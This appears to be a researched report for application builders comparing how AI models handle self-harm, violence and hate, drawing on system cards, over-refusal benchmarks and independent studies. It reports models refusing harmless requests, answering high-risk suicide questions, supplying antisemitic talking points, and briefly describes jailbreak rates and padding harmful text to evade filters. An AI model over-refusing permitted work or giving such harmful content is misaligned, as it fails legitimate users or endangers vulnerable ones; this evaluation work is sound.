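OpenAI tested Astra on especially difficult conversations about self-harm and violence. The danger becomes clear only from the whole conversation, because no single message states a harmful intention. For example, someone might mention giving away their possessions and later ask how long a letter takes to arrive. The model has to detect the pattern and respond in a way that lowers the risk.

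OpenAI ran these conversations on the model alone and again with what it calls "safety context", a system-level safeguard that brings together warning signs from a user's separate conversations. It reported significant gains for Astra on every set. Only the results for the model alone are relevant to model-level training, because safety context gives Astra information from other chats that training could not provide.

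The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which followed on 22 September, performed about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts on the hard prompts, and the differences in the simulated mental health conversations weren't statistically significant. A builder who chooses Luna to save money may therefore not get the improvements reported for Astra.

All three GPT-6 models were much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a fixed set of attacks seeking help with severe violence, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 48.3%, Astra 98.3%, GPT-6 Sol 90.5% and GPT-6 Luna 89.3%. OpenAI had designed the attacks to defeat earlier models, so it expected GPT-5.6 Sol to score low. It also cautioned that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones. That would be a problem for a moderation tool, which has to discuss hateful posts.

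OpenAI keeps changing its models after it publishes their scores. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, within weeks of their release, and another document for a Luna update dated 29 October. A builder therefore needs to check which model version the scores describe before relying on them.

### Voice and images

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice models that replaced Advanced Voice Mode in July, which can listen and speak at the same time. One of OpenAI's two sets of tests used recordings that real users had agreed to share, chosen because the older models had answered them badly. For the other set, OpenAI used its safety policies to write prompts for rare and difficult cases, then converted them to speech.

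| Test | Real recordings: older model | Real recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: older model | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Hate | Not reported | Not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |

On the synthetic prompts, the new model improved greatly in every category. On the real recordings, it improved less on self-harm and not at all on mental health. Its score for emotional reliance on those recordings fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

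OpenAI says real conversations tend to be longer and more ambiguous than synthetic prompts, and users can be persistent in steering the model towards unsafe answers. Prompts written from a policy test whether the model has learned that policy, but a lonely person may never say anything the policy describes. The perfect score for hate comes only from synthetic prompts, so it is weaker evidence than the self-harm result.

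The smaller voice model, which free users get by default, scored 0.92 for self-harm on the real recordings, compared with 0.96 for the paid users' version. It scored 0.78 for emotional reliance, the same as its predecessor.

Voice also requires different system-level safeguards. OpenAI checks speech during the conversation and can interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support as text or end the call. As far as the card describes the grading, the voice models' scores cover only the models' own answers, so they don't measure how often these interventions would stop or remedy a bad answer.

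In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.999 for hate and 0.989 for self-harm on requests that combine text with a picture, higher than on text alone. The image tests use different requests and may be easier, so these scores don't show that Sol handles pictures better. In the August tests, Sol scored 0.986 for hate and 0.923 for self-harm with images. OpenAI tested a different version of Sol in August and ran it with little reasoning, and either change could have lowered the self-harm score. Astra's image scores were generally higher than Sol's, although its hate score was lower, but not significantly.

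### How Anthropic tests Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out in June. The two models share the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and hacking, while only selected partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September.

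Anthropic runs most of its safety tests twice, once through the API with no system prompt and once with the system prompt it uses on Claude.ai.

The single-turn tests cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 gave a harmless answer to 97.09% of harmful requests, and Fable 5.1 to 94.67%. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 reached 99.53%. These averages don't show how Claude handles hate, and neither card has a separate section on it. Fable 5.1 scored lower than Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic attributed mainly to answers about illegal drugs, so hate doesn't seem to have been a main cause.

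The reviewers' comments on violent extremism are the most relevant to hate in long conversations. In June they praised Mythos 5 for judging a conversation as a whole. When a simulated user proposed to "start fresh" after a refusal, the model still took the earlier messages into account. Mythos 5.1 did worse on extremism, as it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist when the user framed the request as an academic or historical exercise. In several areas, it also sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

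For self-harm Anthropic gives more detail. Its policy experts write a description of a simulated user, including the person's character, aims and tactics. A Claude model then plays that user while the tested model responds. Anthropic counts a conversation as a success only if the tested model behaves appropriately from beginning to end. The June results were:

| Model | Single message, no system prompt | Whole conversation, no system prompt | Whole conversation, Claude.ai |
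|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.65% | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.60% | 70% (± 13) | Not available there |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.21% | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (± 14) | Not available there |

On self-harm, Mythos 5 had the highest score for single messages and the lowest for whole conversations. A builder who looked only at the single-message scores would overestimate how well the model handles the subject.

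These percentages aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.901, so they don't show that ChatGPT is much safer. OpenAI counts compliant answers, while Anthropic counts conversations without a single lapse, and the two methods can give very different figures for the same model. For example, if a conversation had ten answers, and each independently had a 90.1% chance of complying, only 35% of conversations would be free of violations. In practice bad answers probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true share would be higher. The companies also use different simulated users and different rules.

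### The decline in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 handled long conversations about self-harm worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. The drop in score from 70% to 54% is weak evidence for this on its own, because the margins of error overlap. If these are the usual 95% margins, each score is based on only about 50 conversations. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath but scored four points apart, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance.

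The stronger evidence comes from the policy experts who read the conversations. Anthropic describes their assessment of Mythos 5 as mixed, but slightly less favorable overall than for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 suggested substitutes for self-harm more often and in greater variety, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker. Clinicians disagree about such substitutes, and research hasn't shown that they reduce the urge. The model was also more likely to introduce a diagnosis the user hadn't mentioned, such as calling their distress depression. It still sometimes accepted self-harm as an effective way to cope, or agreed with a user's reasons for avoiding professional help, about as often as its predecessor had.

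The experts noticed that Mythos 5 responded better than Mythos Preview when users made hopeless statements such as "nothing will change". Mythos Preview sometimes agreed too readily. Mythos 5 more reliably acknowledged how the person felt without endorsing the belief, then moved towards something more hopeful.

Anthropic responded by adding instructions to the Claude.ai system prompt before launch. Fable 5's success rate in whole conversations rose from 58% to 96%, far more than chance could explain. The instructions reduced the suggested substitutes and the unprompted diagnoses, and partly corrected the model's tendency to agree with users who avoided help. They had less effect on its tendency to accept self-harm as a way of coping, which Anthropic said it might have to address in training.

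This fix caused few needless refusals. On Claude.ai, Fable 5 declined 0.45% of harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, compared with none when it had no system prompt. But in long conversations about child safety, Sonnet 4.6 did worse with a system prompt. It behaved appropriately 85% of the time on Claude.ai, compared with 92% without a system prompt.

Three months later the weakness remained. Anthropic reported 60% for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, which is within the margin of error of Mythos 5's 54%. The other current models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, did only a little better, at 69% and 63%. All of them reached at least 90% on Claude.ai. The reviewers did see modest progress in Mythos 5.1's responses, which suggested fewer substitutes, asked more often about suicidal thoughts, and better distinguished those thoughts from an urge to self-harm without wanting to die.

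The September card also gives Fable 5 a Claude.ai score of 100%, instead of the 96% that Anthropic published in June. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its tests. The test has only about 50 conversations, so four points amount to about two of them, but the change is another reason not to compare figures from different cards.

Builders on the API start without Anthropic's prompt, so the difference between results with and without it matters more to them than any change from one model to the next.

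### Criticism from CAISS

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), at the Norwegian research organisation Simula, examined how Anthropic presented these results. It compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but didn't test the models itself. In Simula's summary of the findings, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the researchers object that Anthropic reported several declines in safety, including the one on self-harm, "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They call this the clearest sign that the company presented the model more favourably than the evidence justified.

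The criticism is fair about emphasis, but Anthropic did disclose the decline. In the summary at the front of its card, Anthropic begins the paragraph on harmful content by saying that the new models perform similarly to earlier ones. Two sentences later, it mentions "some regressions" in discussions of suicide and self-harm, and adds that changes to the Claude.ai system prompt largely fixed the problems. Readers have to reach the detailed tables to learn that, without the prompt, the model behaved appropriately throughout in only about half of the test conversations.

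CAISS also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because they depend on Anthropic's internal tools, private methods or large amounts of computing power. Outside researchers can't rerun the companies' self-harm tests either, because OpenAI builds its tests from users' conversations, which it can't simply publish, and Anthropic relies on scenarios its own staff write. Each company also decides what counts as a failure in its own tests, though their willingness to publish poor results makes the figures more believable.

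Simula reports that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material that had leaked into its training data. The researchers consider declines in safety an industry-wide problem, and found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's later figures also show a decline for self-harm. In the July table, the score falls from 0.987 for GPT-5.4 to 0.917 for GPT-5.5, and none of the three GPT-5.6 models scores as high as GPT-5.4.

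## Hate and toxicity: what gets through and what is wrongly refused

OpenAI's recent models score close to the maximum on the company's own tests for hate. But a model could get a perfect score on those tests by refusing every message that mentions an ethnic group, which would make it useless to moderators and history teachers. To judge how a model handles hate, an application builder needs to know both how often it produces hateful content (a miss) and how often it refuses a harmless request (an over-refusal).

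Both errors arise when the model decides which requests to refuse. A provider that moves the line between allowed and refused requests to prevent one error causes more of the other. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests that contain slurs or discuss hate. A hundred ask for new hateful material, and the other 900 come from moderators, students and others with harmless purposes. The counts in the table are invented.

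| Model | Hateful requests answered (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 900) | Total refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient line | 30 | 9 | 79 |
| Middle line | 12 | 45 | 133 |
| Strict line | 3 | 180 | 277 |
| A better model | 5 | 18 | 113 |

The first three rows show the same model with the refusal line in different places. Moving the line from the middle to the strict position prevents nine hateful answers but causes 135 more needless refusals. That trade-off might be acceptable for a children's app, but probably not for a moderation tool. The better model distinguishes more accurately between requests it should refuse and those it should answer, so it makes fewer of both errors than the first model at the middle position and refuses less often overall.

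Counting refusals alone would therefore put these models in the wrong order. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test that uses biology prompts, compares models by Youden's J. For the table above, J is the share of hateful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that refuses at random gets 0. The strict line gets 0.77 and the better model gets 0.93. Among the real models tested in *RefusalBench*, Kimi K2.6 refused most often but had a J near zero, while Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 despite refusing roughly half as often. The ranking might be quite different for hate, but the same problem affects any safety score that leaves out harmless requests.

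### Hateful text inside a harmless task

Some harmful content gets through in response to requests that look routine. In the study of translation and similar tasks described earlier, Chu and colleagues had an uncensored model write harmful texts and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. They combined each text with nine tasks, such as translating, summarising or extending it, and used the same classifier to label the answers.

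Hate was the best-protected of the ten categories. On average, a hateful text led to a harmful answer in 0.9 of the nine tasks, compared with 4.8 for a text containing graphic violence. Results varied widely between models, though, and the newer ones did worse.

| Model | Hate: tasks with a harmful answer (of 9) | Harassment: tasks with a harmful answer (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
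| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.38 | 3.08 |
| Qwen3 | 1.72 | 3.85 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.88 | 3.96 |

A model that followed OpenAI's exception for pasted-in text more closely would do worse on this test, so what looks like a serious decline from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2 may not be one. The gap between hate and harassment fits the higher rank OpenAI gives its rule on hate.

The results for each task help separate real misses from disputed ones. Across all models and all ten kinds of harm, the disputed tasks had the highest rates of harmful answers, about half for translation and 40% for summarising. The rate was 7% when models were asked to write new posts about an invented ethnic group on the same topic as the harmful text, but 27% when they were asked to extend the text. The 27% rate is a weakness by either standard, because OpenAI's exception doesn't allow a model to add hateful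 material of its own.

The classifier's labels are rough, so small differences between models mean little here. Chu and colleagues compared several classifiers with human judgements of 600 answers, and the best matched those judgements about 80% of the time.

A builder can reduce these misses by telling the model to check the material for safety before starting. In the researchers' tests, models given this instruction produced far fewer harmful translations of hateful texts. A moderation tool couldn't use the instruction without refusing the posts it is supposed to read. Outside filters were easier to defeat. Surrounding the harmful text with longer harmless text cut the detection rate of each of the four filters tested by at least 25 percentage points.

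### The ADL's comparison of six chatbots

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) presents its AI Index, which compares how chatbots respond to antisemitic and extremist material. Between August and October 2025, ADL's researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models, and human and AI evaluators assessed the answers. The chats covered 37 topics in three groups:

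- "Anti-Jewish" material, which means old stereotypes and conspiracy theories, including Holocaust denial.
- "Anti-Zionist" material, which targets Zionists or Zionism.
- "Extremist" material, which ranges from white supremacy to arguments for burning down polluting companies.

Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. *Grok is the most antisemitic chatbot according to the ADL* reports that Claude scored 90 on anti-Jewish material but only 62 on extremist material, still the best result in that category.

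Some of the Index's prompts test for coded hate by taking an old conspiracy theory about Jews and replacing "Jews" with "Zionists". ADL's researchers also showed the models a magazine cover that blamed Zionists for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and asked for talking points to support the claim. Many models supplied them.

Polite wording can also get hateful ideas past a model. DeepSeek refused to write talking points for Holocaust denial, but it agreed to write some about Jewish influence on American finance in the style of an academic history. An answer like that contains no slurs or threats, so a model or filter that checks for offensive words will miss it.

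Daniel Kelley, who directs ADL's work on technology, thinks models handle extremism badly partly because companies focus on catastrophic harms such as chemical weapons. That is plausible, and OpenAI's jailbreak tests have a similar emphasis.

The Index has three weaknesses that matter to builders, starting with its scoring rule. Outside the survey questions, ADL gave the highest marks to answers that told the user the prompt was harmful and explained why. A low score can therefore mean that a model wrote propaganda, or just that it answered without a warning.

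ADL's categories are also open to dispute. The anti-Zionist prompts include conspiracy theories, but also the claim that the United Nations had no right to create Israel. People argue about that claim in law and politics, and a model that fairly set out both sides might lose marks. Other Jewish groups and some of ADL's own staff have criticised its definitions and its positions on anti-Zionism. The anti-Jewish scores are therefore more reliable, and they still show a wide gap, with Claude at 90 and Grok below 35.

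Finally, ADL's announcement describes no harmless requests for comparison. A chatbot that lectured everyone who mentioned Jews or Israel might do very well.

For an earlier report, from March 2025, ADL asked four models how far they agreed with a series of statements. Meta objected that people usually ask open-ended questions and don't choose from a list of answers, according to Jewish News' *Leading AI tools show antisemitic and anti-Israel bias, ADL finds*. The 2026 Index partly answers this reasonable objection by adding open-ended questions, longer conversations, documents and images. Models did best on the survey questions and worst when summarising documents, so the survey format probably made them look better than they are in ordinary use. Grok recognised most anti-Jewish statements in a survey, but scored zero on some of the document tasks.

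All these results are for models from 2025. ADL labels the Index "Beta" and acknowledges that the same tests could give different results today.

### Weaker protection in other languages

ADL ran a smaller test, described in *Lost in Translation*, in March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions, ten times each in English and ten times each in Persian. All four were less likely to identify and reject antisemitism when asked in Persian.

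One question described American behaviour with a word that uses Jewishness as an insult. Gemini called the word antisemitic when asked in English, but when asked in Persian it mostly discussed national interests and rarely mentioned antisemitism. According to ADL, this is because the insult is common in everyday Persian and far less Persian text identifies such language as prejudice, so a model has fewer examples to learn from.

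The size of the gap is uncertain. ADL published a close reading of the answers but no failure rates. It used Gemini to translate the Persian answers into English, which could have softened some of them. A native speaker checked only a sample of 20. ADL also reports 800 answers, although the design it describes should have produced 640.

Some of the gap arose because the models were worse in Persian generally, including at recognising slurs, and not because of safety training. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links to sources, while its Persian answers contained none. Some Persian answers treated the war as something that might happen in future.

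A moderation classifier won't necessarily close the gap. Shan and Yang (2025), in *SEALGuard*, tested two classifiers on many kinds of unsafe prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. OpenAI's classifier caught 60% of the English prompts but only 29% in the multilingual test. Meta's LlamaGuard fell from 59% to 50%. A builder who adds OpenAI's classifier to an app in Lao or Burmese may get much less protection than the English results suggest.

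Shan and Yang trained their own classifier on the same ten languages, and it caught 97% of the unsafe prompts. It would probably do less well on real messages, because they built the test data in the same way as the training data. Still, the result suggests that the weakness comes mainly from a shortage of training examples, which a provider can fix.

### Prejudice without hateful words

A model can also treat people unfairly without writing anything a filter would flag. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published the best-known evidence in *Nature* in 2024. They showed language models, including GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked the models to describe the writer without telling them the writer's race.

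When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the models described them fairly positively, but they described people who wrote in African American English much more negatively. The models also matched those writers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. Training on human feedback had reduced the open prejudice but had not removed the hidden prejudice.

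This follows from the training methods described earlier, which reward a model for refusing a racist request or leaving racist content out of an answer. A request to rate a job application contains nothing to refuse, and a low rating contains no offensive words, so the grader has nothing to mark down.

Those models are old, so the results can't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would judge the same writers. But researchers have found similar associations in more recent chatbots. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes* describes Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman's study of how AI models represent Jewish people. *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026) reports that popular chatbots were more likely to associate Jews with privilege and dominance, and less likely to associate them with warmth.

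A builder who uses a model to sort job applications or tenants therefore can't rely on its scores for hate to rule out bias. A better test is to submit the same application twice, changing only the dialect or the name, and compare the results.

### How researchers began to measure over-refusal

By 2023, users were complaining that some chatbots refused obviously innocent questions. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also includes 200 unsafe questions, so that a model can't get full marks by answering everything.

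Three of the ten types of safe question relate to hate. One asks about discrimination against things that can't suffer it, such as white grapes. Another asks why a real group can't do something impossible, such as travel through time. The third asks about painful historical events, such as the Trail of Tears, the forced removal of Native Americans.

Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of all safe questions and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 60% of the questions about grapes and similar things, and 32% of those about history. After criticism from these researchers and others, Meta removed the system prompt, and full refusals fell to 14%. An early Mistral model answered almost every safe question but also complied with extremely unsafe ones. GPT-4 did best, refusing all but one of the unsafe questions and fully refusing 6% of the safe ones.

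Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models had become too sensitive to particular words. If so, the same fault can make a model wrongly refuse a history student who writes "genocide" and also help a propagandist who writes politely.

XSTest soon became too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harder prompts. One model wrote toxic prompts and rewrote each as several harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. The resulting dataset has 80,000 harmless prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, plus 600 toxic prompts for comparison.

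Among 32 models tested, those that rejected more toxic prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Most models seemed to have become safer by refusing more requests of both kinds, and few seemed to have become better at telling toxic requests from harmless ones.

The results for hate show how far providers moved the line between versions. These are the refusal rates on the harmless prompts about hate in the hard set:

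| Provider | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1: 100% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 61% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B: 99% | Llama 3.1 70B: 6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023: 34% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024: 1% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 27% | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 87% |

The later version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer harmless requests, but it rejected only 62% of the toxic prompts. Google's newer models became safer while refusing far more harmless requests. GPT-4o was one of the few models that did fairly well at both rejecting toxic prompts and answering harmless ones.

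These percentages exaggerate how often people met a needless refusal. Cui and colleagues built the hard set from prompts that at least three leading models had refused. On the full set of 80,000, which also contains many borderline requests, Claude 2.1 refused 73%. Some refusals may also have been correct, because some of the prompts may have been toxic. The researchers estimated that if a tenth of the rewritten prompts were toxic before the vote, about 2% of those kept after it would still be toxic.

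The 32 models differed in many ways, so comparing them can't prove that stricter training caused the extra refusals. Cui and colleagues got better evidence by giving four models a system prompt that told them to be both helpful and safe. All four then refused more toxic prompts and more harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected about 35% more of the toxic prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large rejected about 20% more of the toxic prompts and only 10% more of the harmless ones. Builders who add a line about safety to the system prompt can find out whether it does more good than harm only by testing both kinds of request.

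### Whether the 2026 models have escaped the trade-off

The providers' figures for models such as GPT-6 Astra suggest that they have, at least in part. Independent tests support some of this.

In August 2026, Jordan tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the older test sets (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe questions. Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard set, a large improvement on the 91% that Cui and colleagues measured for Claude 3 Opus.

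A separate classifier blocked a further 17.4% of the hard prompts, so Opus 5 never answered them. In total, nearly a quarter of these supposedly harmless requests failed, and a builder who counted only the model's refusals would miss most of these failures. Anthropic's classifiers tend to focus on subjects such as biology and hacking, so hate may account for few of the blocks.

OpenAI's moderation classifier raises a similar problem. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) measured how models handled Wikipedia articles from July to September 2025. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 1.2%, while OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.4%. If a builder used GPT-5 and blocked everything the classifier flagged, the filter could block more encyclopaedia text than the model refused.

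The old test sets are also easier for new models than they should be. Both have been public for years, so providers may have trained on them. OR-Bench's hard prompts are the ones that models wrongly refused in 2024, so we shouldn't expect 2026 models to refuse the same ones.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models in a different field, giving orders to robots that care for patients. Across all 72, there was almost no correlation between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones. But within some model families, the more cautious versions refused more harmless instructions.

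The invented table at the start of this section shows how both findings can be true. Some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so they can make fewer errors of both kinds. For any one model, changing how readily it refuses still reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The same is probably true of hate, where training has probably improved the tradeoff a great deal since 2024 without removing it. None of these studies measured both errors on hate in the same 2026 models, so the size of the improvement is still a guess.

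### Who bears each error

Builders will hear much more about harmless requests the model refuses than about hateful posts it writes. Users notice a refusal at once, but the people targeted by hateful posts usually never see the conversation and can't complain to the builder. Complaints alone could therefore push builders to be too lenient.

Over-refusals mostly affect people who have a reason to handle hateful text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) asked models to edit posts written by people, and some models refused when a post contained hate speech. It had to find those refusals and remove them from the analysis. A historian who used a model to process an archive would have the same problem, and might not notice that the most hateful documents were missing from the results.

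Moderators sometimes want a model to rewrite a hateful post without the hate. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) treats refusing that request as an error, because the task requires hateful text as input. It also counts an unnecessary lecture added to the rewritten post as a partial refusal. ADL, by contrast, gave its best marks to answers that warned the user and explained the harm. The disagreement is partly about the audience, since a teenager who has just met a conspiracy theory may need an explanation that a moderator reviewing hundreds of posts a day doesn't.

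Members of targeted groups can suffer from both errors. They are the targets of the abuse that gets through, and they may also be wrongly refused when they mention their own identity, quote insults they have received or use a reclaimed slur among friends. Like older toxicity detectors, Llama 2 had trouble with harmless mentions of a group, and it fully or partly refused 40% of XSTest's absurd questions about real groups.

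Automated moderation still misclassifies rude language as hate. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested open-source classifiers and the Perspective API on tweets in several languages. In every language, fully automatic removal would have either deleted a lot of harmless content or missed much of the hate. On average, 38% of the tweets that the best classifiers rated most hateful were profane or aggressive but attacked no protected group.

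The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at labeling each one as hateful or not, and they consistently placed hateful tweets near the top. A builder can use the ranking to choose which posts a human moderator reads first, and let the moderator decide which to remove.

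## Self-harm: what independent tests of chatbots found

In 2025 Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and colleagues published a test of how chatbots answer questions about suicide. Some of their 30 questions asked for statistics or advice, and others asked for information that could help someone carry out an attempt. Three psychiatrists and ten psychologists rated the risk of answering each question directly, from very low to very high. The researchers then asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times.

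The chatbots agreed with the clinicians at the two extremes. ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk question, and none of the three chatbots answered a very-high-risk one, which McBain called "quite reassuring" in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). The clinicians' ratings made little difference between the extremes. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reports that the odds of a direct answer to low-, medium- and high-risk questions were not statistically different from the odds for very-low-risk ones. ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions about how lethal particular methods are.

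A direct answer can be appropriate, such as when someone asks how to help a suicidal friend, so this measure indicates danger only for the riskier questions.

### The same questions in 2026

McBain's group repeated the test in March 2026 on GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each question 100 times in the provider's own app and 100 times through an API with no system prompt (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*). The table gives the share of the 30,000 replies that were direct.

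| Clinicians' risk rating | Questions | Through the API | In the provider's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 100% | 99% |
| Low | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| Medium | 10 | 87% | 71% |
| High | 5 | 80% | 48% |
| Very high | 6 | 25% | 5% |

These models seem to become more cautious as the risk rises, but through the API they answered four-fifths of the high-risk questions directly.

Three of the six very-high-risk questions ask outright how to make a suicide attempt succeed, and the models answered them directly only three times in 3,000 tries. The other three ask for a technical fact that would serve the same purpose, without asking for help with an attempt. Through the API, the models answered those about half the time. Their training seems to have made them better at recognising openly dangerous requests than dangerous information.

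Claude had the largest gap between API and app. Sonnet 4.6 answered 48% of the very-high-risk questions through the API and none in the Claude app. ChatGPT's gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, with one direct answer in 600 through the API and 35 in the app.

Newer models weren't always more cautious. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to three successive OpenAI models. GPT-5 answered 34% of the high-risk questions directly, GPT-5.1 answered 79% and GPT-5.2 answered 56%. Most of these researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental health chatbot they compared with OpenAI's models. Their affiliation is a reason to treat Ash's results with caution, but it matters less when comparing GPT models with each other.

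Research groups report different figures, even for the same questions. Another version of the Slingshot study, also called *Beyond Simulations* (2026), reports a direct-answer rate of 22% for Gemini 3 Flash, while Cantor and colleagues measured 71% through the API. The two groups probably distinguished direct from indirect answers differently.

### Chatbots in the therapist's role

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) asked in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* whether a chatbot could replace a therapist. They took their standards from ten clinical guidance documents and wrote ten test messages, two for each of five symptoms, including suicidal thoughts, delusions and mania. They also inserted the messages into transcripts of real therapy sessions to see whether the earlier conversation changed the chatbot's answers.

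Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time, even with a system prompt that summarised good practice. Their answers were worst for delusions, where GPT-4o's were appropriate about 45% of the time. When a user claimed to be dead, none of the models' answers stated that the user was alive. Five commercial therapy bots answered only about half of the messages appropriately.

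A test of ten messages is small, and the models it covered are now old. Current models do much better in *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which tested 33 models in 125 configurations. Each configuration talked with the same 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. The patients' problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and drug misuse, and some patients showed no sign of risk. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on handling risk, with 96 out of 100, and the weakest configuration scored 52. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 99.

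The chatbots' weak point was asking questions to explore the risk, which means finding out how much danger the person is in and what protects them. Scores for this averaged 79.9 and went as low as 22, while scores for clinical judgement averaged 99.8. A model can respond kindly and recommend help without asking whether the person is in immediate danger.

K-Bench may make the models look somewhat better than they are. GPT-4o played the patients, and the researchers checked its realism only against real conversations with people who showed no risk, so its portrayal of suicidal patients may be less realistic. GPT-4o also did the grading, though it matched the clinicians' agreed ratings on 94% of items.

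### Distress that emerges over many messages

GPT-5.5 did very badly in a test where the user hadn't come to talk about mental health. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, wrote a 21-message conversation in which someone asks for everyday help, such as what to cook or how to reply to a friend. They worked with three community mental health support workers to add five small signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The depressed user, for example, mentions poor sleep, loss of appetite and avoiding people. None of the signs amounts to a crisis, but together they should cause concern.

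In one version, all five signs appeared in the last message. In the other, they appeared one at a time, ending with the fifth in the last message. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a model should respond after that message, and the researchers counted the replies that were at least that strong.

| Model | Signs all in one message | Signs spread over the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
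| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

Despite the 3% figure, GPT-5.5 made at least a gentle suggestion of support in 71% of the conversations where the signs of distress were spread out. The support workers wanted something firmer in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3's failures were more serious. When the signs were spread out, 57% of its replies didn't acknowledge the distress, compared with 1% when the signs came together.

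A Claude model graded the replies, and it might have favoured Claude's. One of the researchers scored 80 of the replies without knowing which version they came from, and agreed closely with the grader. A more serious limitation is that the user follows a script, so if a model asks "are you all right?", the user ignores it and asks another question about dinner. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning and used no system prompt.

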